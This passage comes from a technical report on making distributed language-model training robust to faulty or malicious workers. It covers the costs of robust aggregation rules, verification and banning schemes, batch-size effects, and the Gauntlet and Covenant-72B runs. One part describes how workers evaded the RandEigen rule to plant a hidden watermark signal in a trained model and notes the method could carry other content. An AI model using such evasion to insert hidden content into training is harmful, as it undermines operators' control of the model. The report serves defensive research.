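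Each chip has 127 counterparts in the other replicas that hold the same part of the model. These 128 chips divide their 3.2 billion values into 128 slices of about 25 million values, or 0.1 GB, each. The chip that aggregates a slice receives 127 copies from the others, about 12.6 GB, or 12.7 GB with its own copy. In a ring reduce-scatter, each chip also receives 127 pieces of 0.1 GB, so the volume of traffic is the same. At 400 gigabits per second, either method takes about a quarter of a second, and sending the results back takes about the same time.

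The robust rule needs more memory, however. A ring can add each piece as it arrives and then discard it, but a robust rule has to keep all 128 copies until it can compare them. Storing them all at once would use 12.7 GB of an H100's 80 GB. The coordinate-wise rules can avoid this by working through the slice in blocks, since a block of one million parameters from 128 replicas takes only 0.5 GB. Krum has to compute all its distances before it can select anything, so it must either store every copy or have the replicas send their gradients twice. Krum also cannot finish any layer before the backward pass ends, whereas ordinary summing can.

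The larger problem may be the extra traffic over slow links. Suppose the cluster keeps its replicas in eight groups of 16, with slower links between groups. With ordinary averaging, chips can add up the values within each group and send only the total to the other groups. A robust rule needs every replica's values separately, so most of the data has to cross the slow links.

| Per chip and step, before results are shared | Summing within groups first | Robust rule by slices |
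|---|---:|---:|
| Total data received | 12.6 GB | 12.6 GB |
| Data received from other groups | 0.7 GB | 11.1 GB |
| Memory for incoming copies | under 1 GB | up to 12.7 GB |

An operator could average within each group and apply the robust rule to the eight group averages. But, as with bucketing, one bad replica would spoil its group's average, so four bad replicas in different groups would be enough to end the honest majority, compared with 64 when the rule compares all 128 replicas. An operator who uses a robust rule also loses the benefit of adding gradients inside the switches, which can roughly halve the traffic of a ring all-reduce because each chip sends its gradient once and receives the total once.

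Computing the rule should add very little work. *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) lists as a weakness of robust rules that their computation often grows with the square of the number of workers. This growth is a serious problem for a single server, but here 16,384 chips share the work. Computing Krum's distances takes about 0.6 trillion operations per chip. Training on a batch of 16 million tokens takes about 2,400 trillion operations per chip, at the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token, so the distances would add less than 0.1%.

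### Early measurements

The first measurements come from much smaller systems built around a server. In *AGGREGATHOR* (2019), Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues added Multi-Krum and Bulyan to TensorFlow. They trained an image network with 1.75 million parameters on 19 workers and one trusted server, all using CPUs. Without an attack, standard TensorFlow reached half its final accuracy in 3 minutes and 9 seconds. Multi-Krum took 19% longer and Bulyan 43% longer. Part of the slowdown came from the new software, which was 7% slower even with plain averaging.

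Aggregation took 27% of the running time with Multi-Krum, 35% with the median and 52% with Bulyan. Damaskinos and colleagues expected these shares to fall for larger models, because their gradients take longer to compute. With ResNet-50, a much larger network, Multi-Krum and Bulyan did scale better with more workers.

They also had to patch TensorFlow, which let any machine in the cluster run operations on any other. One bad worker could therefore overwrite the shared parameters, and no aggregation rule could have prevented it. Their method still depended on an honest server, as ByzShield does. For operators who do not trust the server, they suggest running several copies of it and having each worker use the model that two-thirds of the copies send. This works because honest copies that receive the same gradients produce the same model.

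*Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (2019) presents a method that tolerates up to one-third of the servers and one-third of the workers being Byzantine, even when messages can arrive arbitrarily late. Honest servers may receive different gradients in that setting, so their models drift apart. The method uses medians to bring the models back together.

In *Garfield*, Guerraoui, Guirguis and colleagues (2020) measured how much such protection slows training. They compared the speed of several arrangements with that of ordinary TensorFlow or PyTorch, on models with up to 129 million parameters. The ranges below cover the different models.

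| Arrangement | Slowdown on GPUs | Slowdown on CPUs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Robust rule, one trusted server | 5–219% | 69–492% |
| Plain averaging, spare servers in case one crashes | 7–286% | 83–537% |
| Robust rule, several servers, some possibly bad | 14–292% | 88–544% |
| Robust rule, no servers | 24–429% | 161–1,135% |

Training was faster with a robust rule and one trusted server than with plain averaging and spare servers, so the rule was not the main source of overhead. Guerraoui and colleagues found that communication caused more than 75% of the overhead for ResNet-50 on CPUs, and aggregation less than 11%. In a separate GPU test with gradients of ten million values, the median took about as long as plain averaging, while the time for Multi-Krum and Bulyan grew with the square of the number of gradients.

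The arrangement without servers was slowest because every machine sent its whole gradient to every other machine. In the 405-billion-parameter example, each chip would receive 1.6 TB per step that way, compared with 12.6 GB when the chips divide the gradient into slices. The measured slowdowns are therefore weak evidence about the speed of sliced aggregation on a modern cluster. They do support one result of the calculation above, that moving the gradients takes longer than comparing them.

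### Checking the chips that aggregate

Sliced aggregation removes the server but gives each chip complete control over one slice of the result. A bad chip can return any values for its slice, regardless of the copies it receives.

One remedy is to give every slice to two machines. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, propose this for training over the internet, where participants are paid and may cheat. Their system merges model weights instead of gradients. It creates one slice for every possible pair of participants, so a participant who returns wrong results will disagree with almost everybody and be easy to find. If 10 of 50 participants are bad, only 3.7% of the slices go to two bad participants.

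The main drawback is that each participant downloads twice as much data before merging. The method also assumes that two bad participants will not return the same wrong answer, so the system does not tell participants who shares their slices. This secrecy would not help if two chips made the same error because they share a fault. The duplication also protects only the merging step. Quinque and colleagues merge by simple averaging and mention robust rules as an option, so other checks have to catch a participant who submits bad weights.

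Gorbunov and colleagues check both the gradients and the aggregation, without a trusted server. They assume that fewer than half the participants, or peers, are Byzantine and that every peer can read all the training data. Much of the method depends on hashes, short fingerprints of data that change if the data changes. Each training step works as follows:

1. Each peer computes a gradient on a batch set by a public random seed, so any other peer can repeat the calculation.
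2. It broadcasts a hash of each slice of its gradient, which prevents it from changing the slice later, and sends the slices to the peers that will aggregate them.
3. Each peer checks the copies of its slice against the hashes, applies centred clipping, and broadcasts a hash of the result before sending the result to everyone.
4. The peers draw a random number together. Each one picks a secret number and broadcasts its hash, and they reveal and combine the secrets only when all the hashes are in. Nobody can change a number after seeing the others.
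5. The random number determines a test of the aggregated slices and selects a few validators, each with one peer to check.
6. Each validator recomputes its target's gradient instead of computing a new gradient of its own for the next step.

The test in step 5 works because, once centred clipping has settled on a result, the workers' differences from it add up to zero after each is shortened to at most the clipping radius τ. In the earlier example with seven workers, the values were 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 50 and 60. With τ = 0.5, the rule settles at 1.34, where the clipped differences are −0.44, −0.34, −0.24, −0.04, 0.06, 0.5 and 0.5. If a dishonest aggregator returned 2.0 instead, the clipped differences would add up to −1.5.

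With millions of parameters in a slice, sending all the differences would take as much traffic as sending the gradients to everyone. Each peer instead broadcasts a single number, the inner product of its difference and a random direction. If the numbers for a slice do not add up to zero, the aggregator has cheated. The peers draw the direction only after the aggregator has broadcast its hash, so the aggregator cannot choose an error that the test would miss. Another bad peer could hide the error by reporting a false number, but validators check those numbers too.

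When a validator reports a mismatch, all the other peers repeat the disputed calculation. If the accused peer cheated, they ban it; otherwise they ban the accuser. Some misconduct, such as refusing to send a slice, is visible only to the victim, so any peer can have another removed but must leave too. Each such paired removal excludes at least one Byzantine peer and at most one honest one, so attackers cannot use it to gain a majority. For example, if 7 of 16 peers are Byzantine, at most 6 of the remaining 14 are Byzantine after one paired removal.

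The traffic all these checks add grows with the square of the number of peers but does not depend on the size of the model. With 128 peers, they add on the order of 16,000 numbers per peer, compared with billions of gradient values.

### What bans add to the guarantee

Clipping limits the damage that attackers can do in one step, and bans limit the number of steps in which they can do it. This leads to a stronger guarantee than momentum and clipping alone. Let ε be the target for the norm of the true gradient, σ² the variance of the gradient noise, δ the Byzantine fraction and m the number of validators. Leaving out constants, the number of steps needed is of the order of

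1/ε² + σ²/(nε⁴) + n²δσ²/(mε²)

Only the last term comes from the attackers. The corresponding term in the bound for centred clipping with momentum is δσ²/ε⁴. Halving ε multiplies that term by 16 but multiplies the attackers' term in the new bound by only 4. For a small enough ε, the ordinary noise term σ²/(nε⁴) therefore dominates the new bound, and training takes about as many steps as it would without attackers. On a large cluster, ε may have to be very small before this happens because of the factor n².

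The proof also assumes that extreme gradient values are rare. Gorbunov and colleagues note that this is unrealistic for some language models, including BERT. They analyse a version with extra clipping for such cases, but only when the loss is convex.

### Experiments with validators and bans

The first experiments used 16 peers, seven of them Byzantine, to train ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step. With strong clipping and one validator per step, training recovered from every attack except the small-shift attack of Baruch and colleagues, which required two validators, or an eighth of the computing power. The peers usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps.

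Centred clipping and the geometric median, each run on a trusted server without bans, failed against most of the attacks. The coordinate-wise median did not converge even without an attack, possibly because each peer used only eight images per batch. Without attackers, the new method's final accuracy was within 0.6% of that of ordinary all-reduce.

Attacking only once every ten steps kept the attackers in the run longer, but they did less damage at any one time, and one validator was enough.

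Gorbunov and colleagues also trained ALBERT-large, a small language model, on 16 machines with one GPU each. Training again recovered after the peers banned seven attackers. In a larger test, 31 of 64 machines were Byzantine, with four validators at each step. The peers banned all 31 within 100 to 150 steps, and the loss returned to its normal course after about 150. They ran this test once for each of two attacks. The language-model tests left out the most subtle attacks, the Baruch attack and the inner-product attack of Xie and colleagues, because the attackers would have needed an extra all-reduce at every step to coordinate.

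Centred clipping added little computing time. A training step took 28.6 seconds on average, and three to ten rounds of clipping took 0.36 to 0.60 seconds on a CPU or 0.04 to 0.06 seconds on a GPU. However, most of the step was spent communicating over a slow network. A data-centre step is much shorter, so the same overhead would be a larger share of it.

A company that trains on its own cluster easily meets the requirement that all peers can read the data. But a validator would have to be a whole replica, since that is the unit that computes a gradient. With 128 replicas and one validator per step, checking would use 0.8% of the computing power and would check each replica about once every 128 steps. That is quick enough to catch an attacker who corrupts every step, but a defect that corrupts one step in a thousand would go unnoticed for about 128,000 steps on average. Comparing hashes also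 requires two replicas to get the same result down to the last bit. To achieve this, Ma and colleagues needed a compiler that fixed the order of instructions.

### Sharded parameters

Gorbunov and colleagues assume that each peer has a complete copy of the model and updates it itself. Many large runs save memory by giving up that arrangement. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, describes two versions of the technique, ZeRO-3 and fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP). Each chip permanently stores only a small part, or shard, of each layer. A training step then works like this:

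1. Before computing a layer, each chip collects the missing parameters from the chips that store them.
2. It computes the layer and discards the borrowed parameters, then collects them again for the backward pass.
3. A reduce-scatter combines the gradients and gives each chip the result for its own shard.
4. Each chip updates its shard, and the other chips use the new values in the next step.

Sharding parameters across chips lets a bad chip do harm that gradient aggregation does not check for. Suppose a parameter should be 0.50, but the chip that stores it sends −0.50 to all the others. The honest chips then compute correct gradients for the wrong model. Their gradients differ only by the usual noise, so a robust rule finds no outlier. The combined gradient may point back towards 0.50, but the bad chip is responsible for applying the update and may not do so. In ordinary data parallelism,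 a replica with wrong parameters damages only its own gradient, which the rule can reject.

If the cluster in the earlier calculation fully sharded its model, each of the 16,384 chips would control about 25 million parameters. The chips that receive a shard could compare hashes to check that their copies match. That would catch a chip that sends different values to different replicas, but not one that sends the same wrong values to all of them.

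Another chip would have to repeat the update to catch the second kind of error. By the same calculation, this backup would take about 0.4 GB of extra memory per chip, at 16 bytes per parameter, and another 12.6 GB of incoming gradients per step. Two chips could detect an error, and a third could show which of them was wrong, if the faults were independent.

Long concludes that existing Byzantine-tolerant methods, including the one by Gorbunov and colleagues, do not generalise to sharded training. Hybrid sharding partly avoids this problem by dividing the cluster into groups, each of which stores one complete set of parameters across its chips. A wrong parameter then reaches only the chips in one group. A robust rule that compares the groups' gradients can treat an affected group as one bad worker, but it has fewer workers to compare. With 128 replicas in groups of 16, only eight gradients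 would be left.

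## Accuracy as models, batches and worker counts grow

Researchers have tested the classical robust rules mostly on small networks, so any estimate of their accuracy on a frontier language model has to start from theory. In that theory, the number of parameters matters less than the number of workers and the amount of data each one processes per step.

### How large the error can get

Let g be the true gradient, and let s² be the variance of a single training example's gradient, summed over all parameters. Each of n workers averages b examples, so the total batch is nb.

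1. Averaging b examples divides the variance by b, so one worker's gradient has variance s²/b.
2. In the worst case, the best rules have a squared error of about f/n times that variance.
3. The gradient noise scale, N = s²/‖g‖², is the batch size at which the noise in the averaged gradient is as large as the gradient itself. Replacing s² with N‖g‖² gives

(squared error) / ‖g‖² ≈ f · N / (nb)

If the total batch equals the noise scale, the squared error is about f times the squared gradient, where f is the number of Byzantine replicas. With 13 Byzantine replicas out of 128, the squared error is about 13 times the squared gradient, so the error is about 3.6 times as long as the gradient. Worker momentum of 0.9 divides the noise variance by 19, which reduces the squared error to about 0.7 times the squared gradient.

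The important threshold is 1, because an error shorter than the gradient cannot reverse it. At 0.7, the error is 83% as long as the gradient, so even in the worst case the update goes downhill, though it may make only about a sixth of the normal progress.

This order-of-magnitude calculation leaves out constant factors. It assumes that honest workers draw on the same data, that noise is independent between workers and between steps, and that the true gradient hardly changes over the ten or so steps that the momentum covers. A fixed momentum of 0.9 only shrinks the noise term. Ruan and colleagues proved that momentum can remove it, but with settings that change as the run gets longer.

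The worst case also requires noise in which a few honest workers deviate far in the same direction. If the noise is normally distributed, 13 attackers out of 128 can shift the coordinate-wise median by only about 0.14 standard deviations in every parameter, for a squared error of about 2.6 without momentum and 0.14 with it. Krum can select a vector whose error is as large as one worker's noise, which gives a much larger squared error of about 128, or 7 with momentum.

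The original Krum theorem does not apply here because it allows noise of only a few percent of the gradient norm, and each replica's noise is about 11 times that norm.

The formula does not contain the number of parameters, because extra parameters add to both the noise and the gradient. Splitting the same batch over more workers, with the same fraction of them Byzantine, raises f and therefore the error. One Byzantine worker in 8 gives a squared error of about 1, while 16 in 128 give about 16. If the total batch grows in proportion to the number of workers, so that b stays the same, the error does not change.

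### Noise scale and critical batch size

How noisy a training run is depends on its batch size relative to the noise scale. In *OpenGNS*, Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the noise scale in 433 training runs. In their well-tuned runs of language models with up to 1 billion parameters, it was between 0.5 million and 1 million tokens at the end of training. Larger models had a higher noise scale mainly because they reached a lower loss. At the same training loss, the noise scale was roughly the same for small and large models.

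Frontier batches are larger than that. *LIBRA* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists the batch schedules of several runs, including Llama 3, which went from 4 to 16 million tokens per batch, and MiniMax-01, which went from 16 to 128 million. These models also reach lower losses than a 1-billion-parameter model, so their noise scales are probably higher too, though it is uncertain by how much.

Engineers often use the noise scale to estimate the critical batch size, beyond which a larger batch wastes tokens, but the estimate can be far too low. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured the critical batch size directly by restarting training from saved checkpoints of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, at different batch sizes. It looked for the largest batch that matched the loss of the smaller ones after 2 billion tokens. For both models,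 this size levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower.

Aach and colleagues found a much smaller gap in the same direction. They point out that the test used by Merrill and colleagues accepts larger batches than the original definition. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats the noise scale as a useful intuition rather than an exact estimate.

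This disagreement matters less for robust aggregation, which depends on the noise rather than on the best batch size. If the noise scale is far below the batch size operators use, the effect of corrupted gradients is easier to limit than the calculation above suggests.

The table shows how much this matters for 13 Byzantine replicas out of 128 and a batch of 16 million tokens. The last row assumes that the noise scale equals the critical batch. The critical batch comes from a formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted, which *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives as 22.91 × D^0.47 for D training tokens. For 15 trillion training tokens, the formula predicts a critical batch of about 36 million tokens, but that is a long extrapolation because the paper applied it to runs of at most 152 billion tokens.

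| Assumed noise scale | Squared error ÷ squared gradient, no momentum | Momentum 0.9 | Momentum 0.99 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 million tokens | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 16 million tokens | 13 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| 36 million tokens | 29 | 1.5 | 0.15 |

An operator can work out which row applies from two gradients that a data-parallel run already computes. On average, the squared norm of one replica's gradient is ‖g‖² + s²/b, and that of the averaged gradient is ‖g‖² + s²/(nb). Solving the two equations gives ‖g‖² and s². The result depends on the settings. In one comparison by Aach and colleagues, a higher learning rate changed the measured noise scale almost tenfold.

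The operator would have to repeat the measurement during training. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) reports that gradient noise grows as the parameters move away from their starting values. An attacker who waits until late in a run could therefore hide a larger error, unless the operator has increased the batch size by then.

### Larger batches as a defence

Since each worker's noise variance falls in proportion to its batch, a larger batch is a defence in itself. But it also means fewer updates from the same amount of data. Yang, Shi and Li (2023), in *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out the best compromise when the total number of gradient computations by honest workers is fixed. They took the convergence bound for worker momentum with a robust rule and found the batch per worker that minimises it. Leaving out constants,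 it is

b* ∝ [ δ(1 + cδn) / (n²(1 − δ)) ]^(1/3) · (noise variance)^(2/3) · (total computations)^(1/3)

where δ is the Byzantine fraction and c measures the quality of the rule. The best batch grows with δ. With eight workers and c = 1, it roughly doubles when the number of Byzantine workers rises from one to three. With many workers and a fixed δ, the best total batch grows as n^(2/3), so eight times as many workers call for about four times the total batch.

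The formula gives a batch size of zero when there are no Byzantine workers. Yang and colleagues warn against choosing tiny batches on this basis, because they waste hardware and communication.

They tested the prediction by training ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with eight workers, momentum of 0.9 and the small-shift attack of Baruch and colleagues. These are the test accuracies (%) with the geometric median:

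| Images per worker and step | No attack | 1 of 8 Byzantine | 3 of 8 Byzantine |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 32 | **92.0** | 83.8 | 63.1 |
| 64 | 91.5 | 87.9 | 70.9 |
| 128 | 90.9 | **89.7** | 82.1 |
| 256 | 89.3 | 88.0 | **87.6** |
| 512 | 88.2 | 87.7 | 87.0 |
| 1,024 | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 |

The best batch size rose from 32 to 128 to 256 images as the number of attackers increased. The effect was even larger for weaker aggregation rules. With three attackers, accuracy rose from 33.1% at 32 images to 83.3% at 512 for the coordinate-wise median, and from 38.6% at 32 to 83.5% at 1,024 for Krum.

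Large batches cost accuracy even without an attack, as the first column shows. To reduce that loss, Yang and colleagues normalise the combined momentum:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ · u/‖u‖

where u is the robust rule's output. With three attackers using small shifts, this raised the best accuracy from 83.3% to 86.0% for the median and from 87.5% to 88.5% for centred clipping. Against the inner-product attack of Xie and colleagues, centred clipping improved from 88.5% to 90.7%. Krum stayed at 10%, no better than guessing, at every batch size and with either method.

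These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy of all the methods, because the researchers tried eight learning rates for each setting and reported the best test accuracy. An operator whose large training run is under attack could not do that.

Larger batches are also far less efficient than momentum, which reduces the squared error with almost no overhead. Without momentum, reducing the error from 13 to 0.7 would require increasing the batch from 16 million tokens to about 300 million. A run on 15 trillion tokens would then have about 50,000 updates instead of 940,000, and the batch would be far above the critical sizes that Merrill and colleagues measured.

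### AdamW, Muon and gradient clipping

Most of the proofs cover SGD, but language-model developers usually train with AdamW, which divides each parameter's update by the recent typical size of that parameter's gradient. Dividing this way can enlarge a small bias. Suppose a parameter's true gradient is zero, but an attacker adds a bias of 0.001 to the aggregation rule's output, which also has random variation of 0.001. AdamW divides by about √(0.001² + 0.001²) ≈ 0.0014, so the bias moves the parameter by about 70% of a full learning-rate step every time. The step would be the same if both numbers were a thousand times smaller.

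Comparing the error with the whole gradient, as in the calculation above, therefore does not directly show how much harm the error does under AdamW. The attacker gains most in parameters whose true slopes are close to zero. Momentum still helps because it shrinks the hidden bias, so fewer parameters have slopes smaller than the bias.

Muon, a newer optimizer, orthogonalises the momentum (the running average of the gradient) of each whole weight matrix, which gives the update equal strength in all the independent directions in which the matrix acts. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) combines Muon with a robust aggregation rule. Each worker sends its momentum to the server, which applies the rule and then orthogonalises the result. An attacker can change the direction of the update but not its overall size.

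The convergence guarantee gets weaker as models get wider. It measures errors in the nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values), which can exceed the Frobenius norm by a factor of up to the square root of the matrix's smaller dimension, or 64 for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. In the main theorem, the bound on the aggregation error also cannot in general be less than half the typical distance between honest workers' vectors. A second version of the theorem uses a different measure of robustness, under which the error is small when the Byzantine fraction is small.

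The experiments were more encouraging than the theory. Malinovsky and colleagues trained a language model with 38 million parameters on simple children's stories under four attacks. Muon reached a lower perplexity than SGD or normalised SGD when all three used the same robust rules. In a separate comparison, it also did better than a tuned AdamW.

Clipping the global gradient norm cannot replace a robust rule, because it keeps the direction of the average. If seven of eight replicas send (1, 0) and the eighth sends (0, −1000), the average is (0.875, −125). Clipping it to length 1 gives roughly (0.007, −1), almost exactly the attacker's direction. Normalisation, Muon and taking the sign of every entry have the same weakness when applied after plain averaging.

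Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues faced this problem in a run that anyone could join (*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, 2025). Their optimizer kept only the sign of each entry in the combined update, but one participant could still determine the signs by sending a very large vector, so they scaled every contribution to the same length before averaging. In the example above, the scaled vectors average to (0.875, −0.125), which is 8 degrees from the honest direction.

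Scaling every gradient to the same length limits each worker to an equal share of the average, but attackers can still outweigh honest workers when gradients are noisy. In the example with 128 replicas, if the batch equals the noise scale, each honest gradient is about 11 times as long as the true gradient. After scaling to length 1, its component along the true gradient is only about 0.09. The 115 honest replicas together contribute 0.08 to the average in that direction, and 13 attackers can contribute 0.10 against it. Worker momentum of 0.9 raises the honest contribution to 0.32, about three times what the attackers can contribute.

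### The largest tests under attack

The 38-million-parameter model of Malinovsky and colleagues appears to be the largest language model trained from scratch with a classical rule while under attack. Other tests are smaller. In an experiment that Bolatov and colleagues call "larger-scale", a 0.4-million-parameter model learned to predict characters in Shakespeare, with 3 of 20 workers Byzantine.

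Tests that fine-tune existing models can use larger ones, because fine-tuning takes much less computing power than training from scratch. *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) used the trimmed mean to fine-tune RoBERTa-large, which has about 355 million parameters, under the Baruch attack. With 16 workers, accuracy changed little when the number of Byzantine workers rose from two to four, but it fell noticeably with six.

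However, we can learn little from this about trimming a gradient with 355 million entries, because zero-order methods never compute a gradient. Each worker instead measures how the loss changes when all the parameters move slightly in a random direction. *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Scalable Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, by Egger, Bakshi and Bitar, describes a similar method in which workers exchange only a few numbers per round.

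Above that size, the defences are different. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) used a learned method to protect a 1.2-billion-parameter Llama model during fine-tuning for text classification. In *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock* (2025), Cheng, Sun and colleagues used a blockchain and financial incentives to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model among parties that did not trust one another. They report that the resulting models cut the success rate of adversarial attacks by 68%.

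| Test | Parameters | Type of training | Defence |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Bolatov and colleagues | 0.4 million | From scratch | Robust rule with neighbour mixing |
| Malinovsky and colleagues | 38 million | From scratch | Robust rule with worker momentum |
| *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* | 355 million | Fine-tuning | Trimmed mean, without full gradients |
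| *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* | 1.2 billion | Fine-tuning | Learned method |
| Cheng and colleagues | 70 billion | Fine-tuning | Blockchain and incentives |

A newer family of rules may suit large models better than the classical ones, because these rules bound the error by the noise in the single noisiest direction instead of the total noise. The gradients of 115 honest replicas vary in at most 114 independent directions, and if the noise is spread evenly over them, each direction has less than 1% of the total. The squared error in the 13-of-128 example would then be about 0.1 times the squared gradient instead of 13 times, even without momentum.

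Finding the noisiest direction exactly takes too much computation for a language model, as Huang, Shao and Baluta (2026) explain in *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training*. Practical versions use random projections of the gradients instead. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents the first rule with such a strong bound whose running time grows almost in proportion to the size of its input.

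Huang and colleagues also showed that a patient worker can get a signal past RandEigen, one of these rules. In their scenario, the workers are data owners who want to prove later that a model learned from their text, and the server uses the rule to remove the evidence. The owners train on text with a watermark, a statistical pattern that only someone with a secret key can detect. They then adjust their updates to look like ordinary ones.

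The signal in each update was small, but it built up over many rounds. When watermarked text made up 13.3% of the data, a test on the finished Qwen model detected the watermark (p ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹¹). At 3.3%, the evidence was much weaker (p = 0.018). A watermark is harmless, but the method could presumably carry other content too.

### Gauntlet and Covenant-72B

The largest open training runs with untrusted workers score each contribution by its effect on the loss, rather than using Krum, the median or the trimmed mean. Lidin and colleagues introduced this scoring system, Gauntlet, in a 2025 run that trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds. Participants registered through a blockchain without anyone's approval and earned tokens according to their scores.

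In each round, every participant, or peer, sends a pseudo-gradient, a compressed vector that plays the role of a gradient. A validator then does the following:

1. It picks a few peers at random, five per round in the 1.2-billion-parameter run. For each one it measures the loss on a small sample of data before and after applying that peer's contribution.
2. It ranks these peers against one another and updates a long-term rating for each, because scores from a single round are noisy.
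3. It checks whether the contribution helps more on the data assigned to that peer than on random data. A peer that copies someone else's work should show no such difference.
4. It runs quick checks on a larger group, for example that contributions arrive on time and that each peer's copy of the model is up to date.
5. It selects the peers with the best overall scores, 15 in this run. Their contributions, scaled to equal length, are averaged with equal weight.

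The finished model scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the same as a model the researchers trained with ordinary AdamW for comparison. In simulations, a peer that processed twice as much data correctly received a higher rating, and one whose model was three rounds out of date received a lower one. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may fail to detect some malicious behaviour, and that a peer with a good record can send at least one bad contribution before its rating falls.

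Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used Gauntlet in a much larger run that trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Each peer needed at least eight B200 GPUs. At least 70 different peers took part over the run. On average, 24.4 were active at a time, and the validator used contributions from 16.9 of them, with a maximum of 20.

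A peer in this run did much more work between exchanges than a replica in a data centre. It took 30 local AdamW steps, covering about 12 million tokens, and then computed the total change in its parameters. To save bandwidth, it sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, rounded to two bits each, and kept the remainder to add to its next contribution. The system scaled the selected contributions relative to their median length before averaging them, so a peer could not gain influence by sending a huge vector.

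The finished model was about as good as older models of similar size trained on conventional clusters. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, it scored 80.6%, compared with 84.3% for LLaMA-2-70B.

The run shows that unvetted workers can train a 72-billion-parameter model to a competitive standard. Lidin and colleagues report no experiment in which a capable attacker tried to damage the model, so the run does not measure security. The designers kept spare peers in reserve, so the gap between 24.4 active peers and 16.9 selected ones is not evidence of attacks. Peers earned money for useful work, which attracts people who want to cheat for profit more than people who want to sabotage the model. A loss score would probably miss a backdoor.

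The way the work is arranged should still favour robust aggregation. With 17 workers that each process 12 million tokens per round, and a noise scale of 16 million tokens, the formula gives a squared error of about 0.08 for one Byzantine worker and 0.4 for five. These figures are rough because 30 separate steps are not the same as one large batch.

The compression is a bigger obstacle to the classical rules. Each peer sends a value for only about 1.6% of the parameters and effectively zero for the rest. The coordinate-wise median of 17 such contributions is zero for any parameter unless at least nine peers send a value for it. Replacing the average with a median in this system could discard most of the update, even if every peer were honest.

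## Tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism

Every aggregation rule described so far compares the replicas' finished gradients. While computing those gradients, the chips inside each replica exchange partial sums, activations and tokens, which the rules do not check. A wrong value in these exchanges affects a rule's input only if it changes the replica's gradient.

### How one wrong value spreads

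Take one of Llama 3 405B's 128-chip replicas, with 16 pipeline stages of eight chips each.

Suppose the eight chips of stage 5 are computing one activation. Each produces a partial sum from its own part of the weights, and an all-reduce adds them:

2.0 − 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.3 − 1.2 + 0.4 + 0.0 − 0.3 = 0.8

If the fifth chip returns 2.8 instead of −1.2, the total becomes 4.8, and all eight chips continue with that value.

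Tensor parallelism has no redundant copies to vote over. Each partial sum is a different piece of the calculation, so the values normally differ, and the faulty 2.8 hardly stands out beside the correct 2.0. Replacing the sum with eight times the median would give a wrong answer even without a fault. The median of the eight correct values is 0.05, which gives 0.4, half the correct sum.

The error then spreads through the replica:

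1. The rest of stage 5 computes with the wrong activation. Attention carries the error to later tokens in the same text.
2. Stage 5 sends its output to stage 6, and the error continues to stage 16, where the replica computes the loss.
3. In the backward pass, gradients travel from stage 16 back to stage 1. Each layer computes its weight gradient from its inputs and the gradient it receives from the next layer. After the fault, both can be wrong. Before it, only the second can be.
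4. All 128 chips can end up with wrong gradients for their parts of the model, although 127 of them made no mistake.
5. Each chip combines its gradient with those of its 127 counterparts in the other replicas.

A robust rule can help at step 5, because the other replicas never received the bad value. In a dense model (one without separate experts), one bad chip therefore produces at most one bad worker. But the rule does not identify which of the 128 chips failed, and rejecting the gradient discards the work of all of them.

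Comparing chips earlier would be difficult. Wang explains that a chip's equivalents are the chips holding the same piece of the model in other replicas. Those chips normally process different text, so their activations should differ too.

A single error may also change the gradient too little for the rule to detect. With a batch of 16 million tokens, each of the 128 replicas processes 125,000. If each sequence is 8,000 tokens long, one wrong activation affects at most about a sixteenth of its replica's data. A defect that recurs throughout the batch is more likely to make the whole gradient unusual.

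### How few bad chips it takes

If each chip is bad with probability p, independently of the others, a replica of c chips contains at least one bad chip with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᶜ

A replica of 128 chips has a one-half chance of containing at least one bad chip when 0.54% of chips are bad, which is about 88 chips in a cluster of 16,384. An attacker who could choose where the bad chips went would need only 64 to corrupt half of the 128 replicas, with one bad chip in each.

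The table applies the same calculation to the published layouts that Wang lists. The last column uses Krum's requirement that n exceed 2f + 2.

| Model | Split within a replica | Chips per replica | Replicas | Bad chips at which half the replicas are expected to be bad | Worst placement | Bad replicas Krum tolerates |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Megatron 1T | Tensor 8, pipeline 64 | 512 | 6 | 0.14% | 3 of 3,072 | 1 |
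| Llama 3 405B | Tensor 8, pipeline 16 | 128 | 128 | 0.54% | 64 of 16,384 | 62 |
| MegaScale-MoE | Expert 8, pipeline 15 | 120 | 12 | 0.58% | 6 of 1,440 | 4 |
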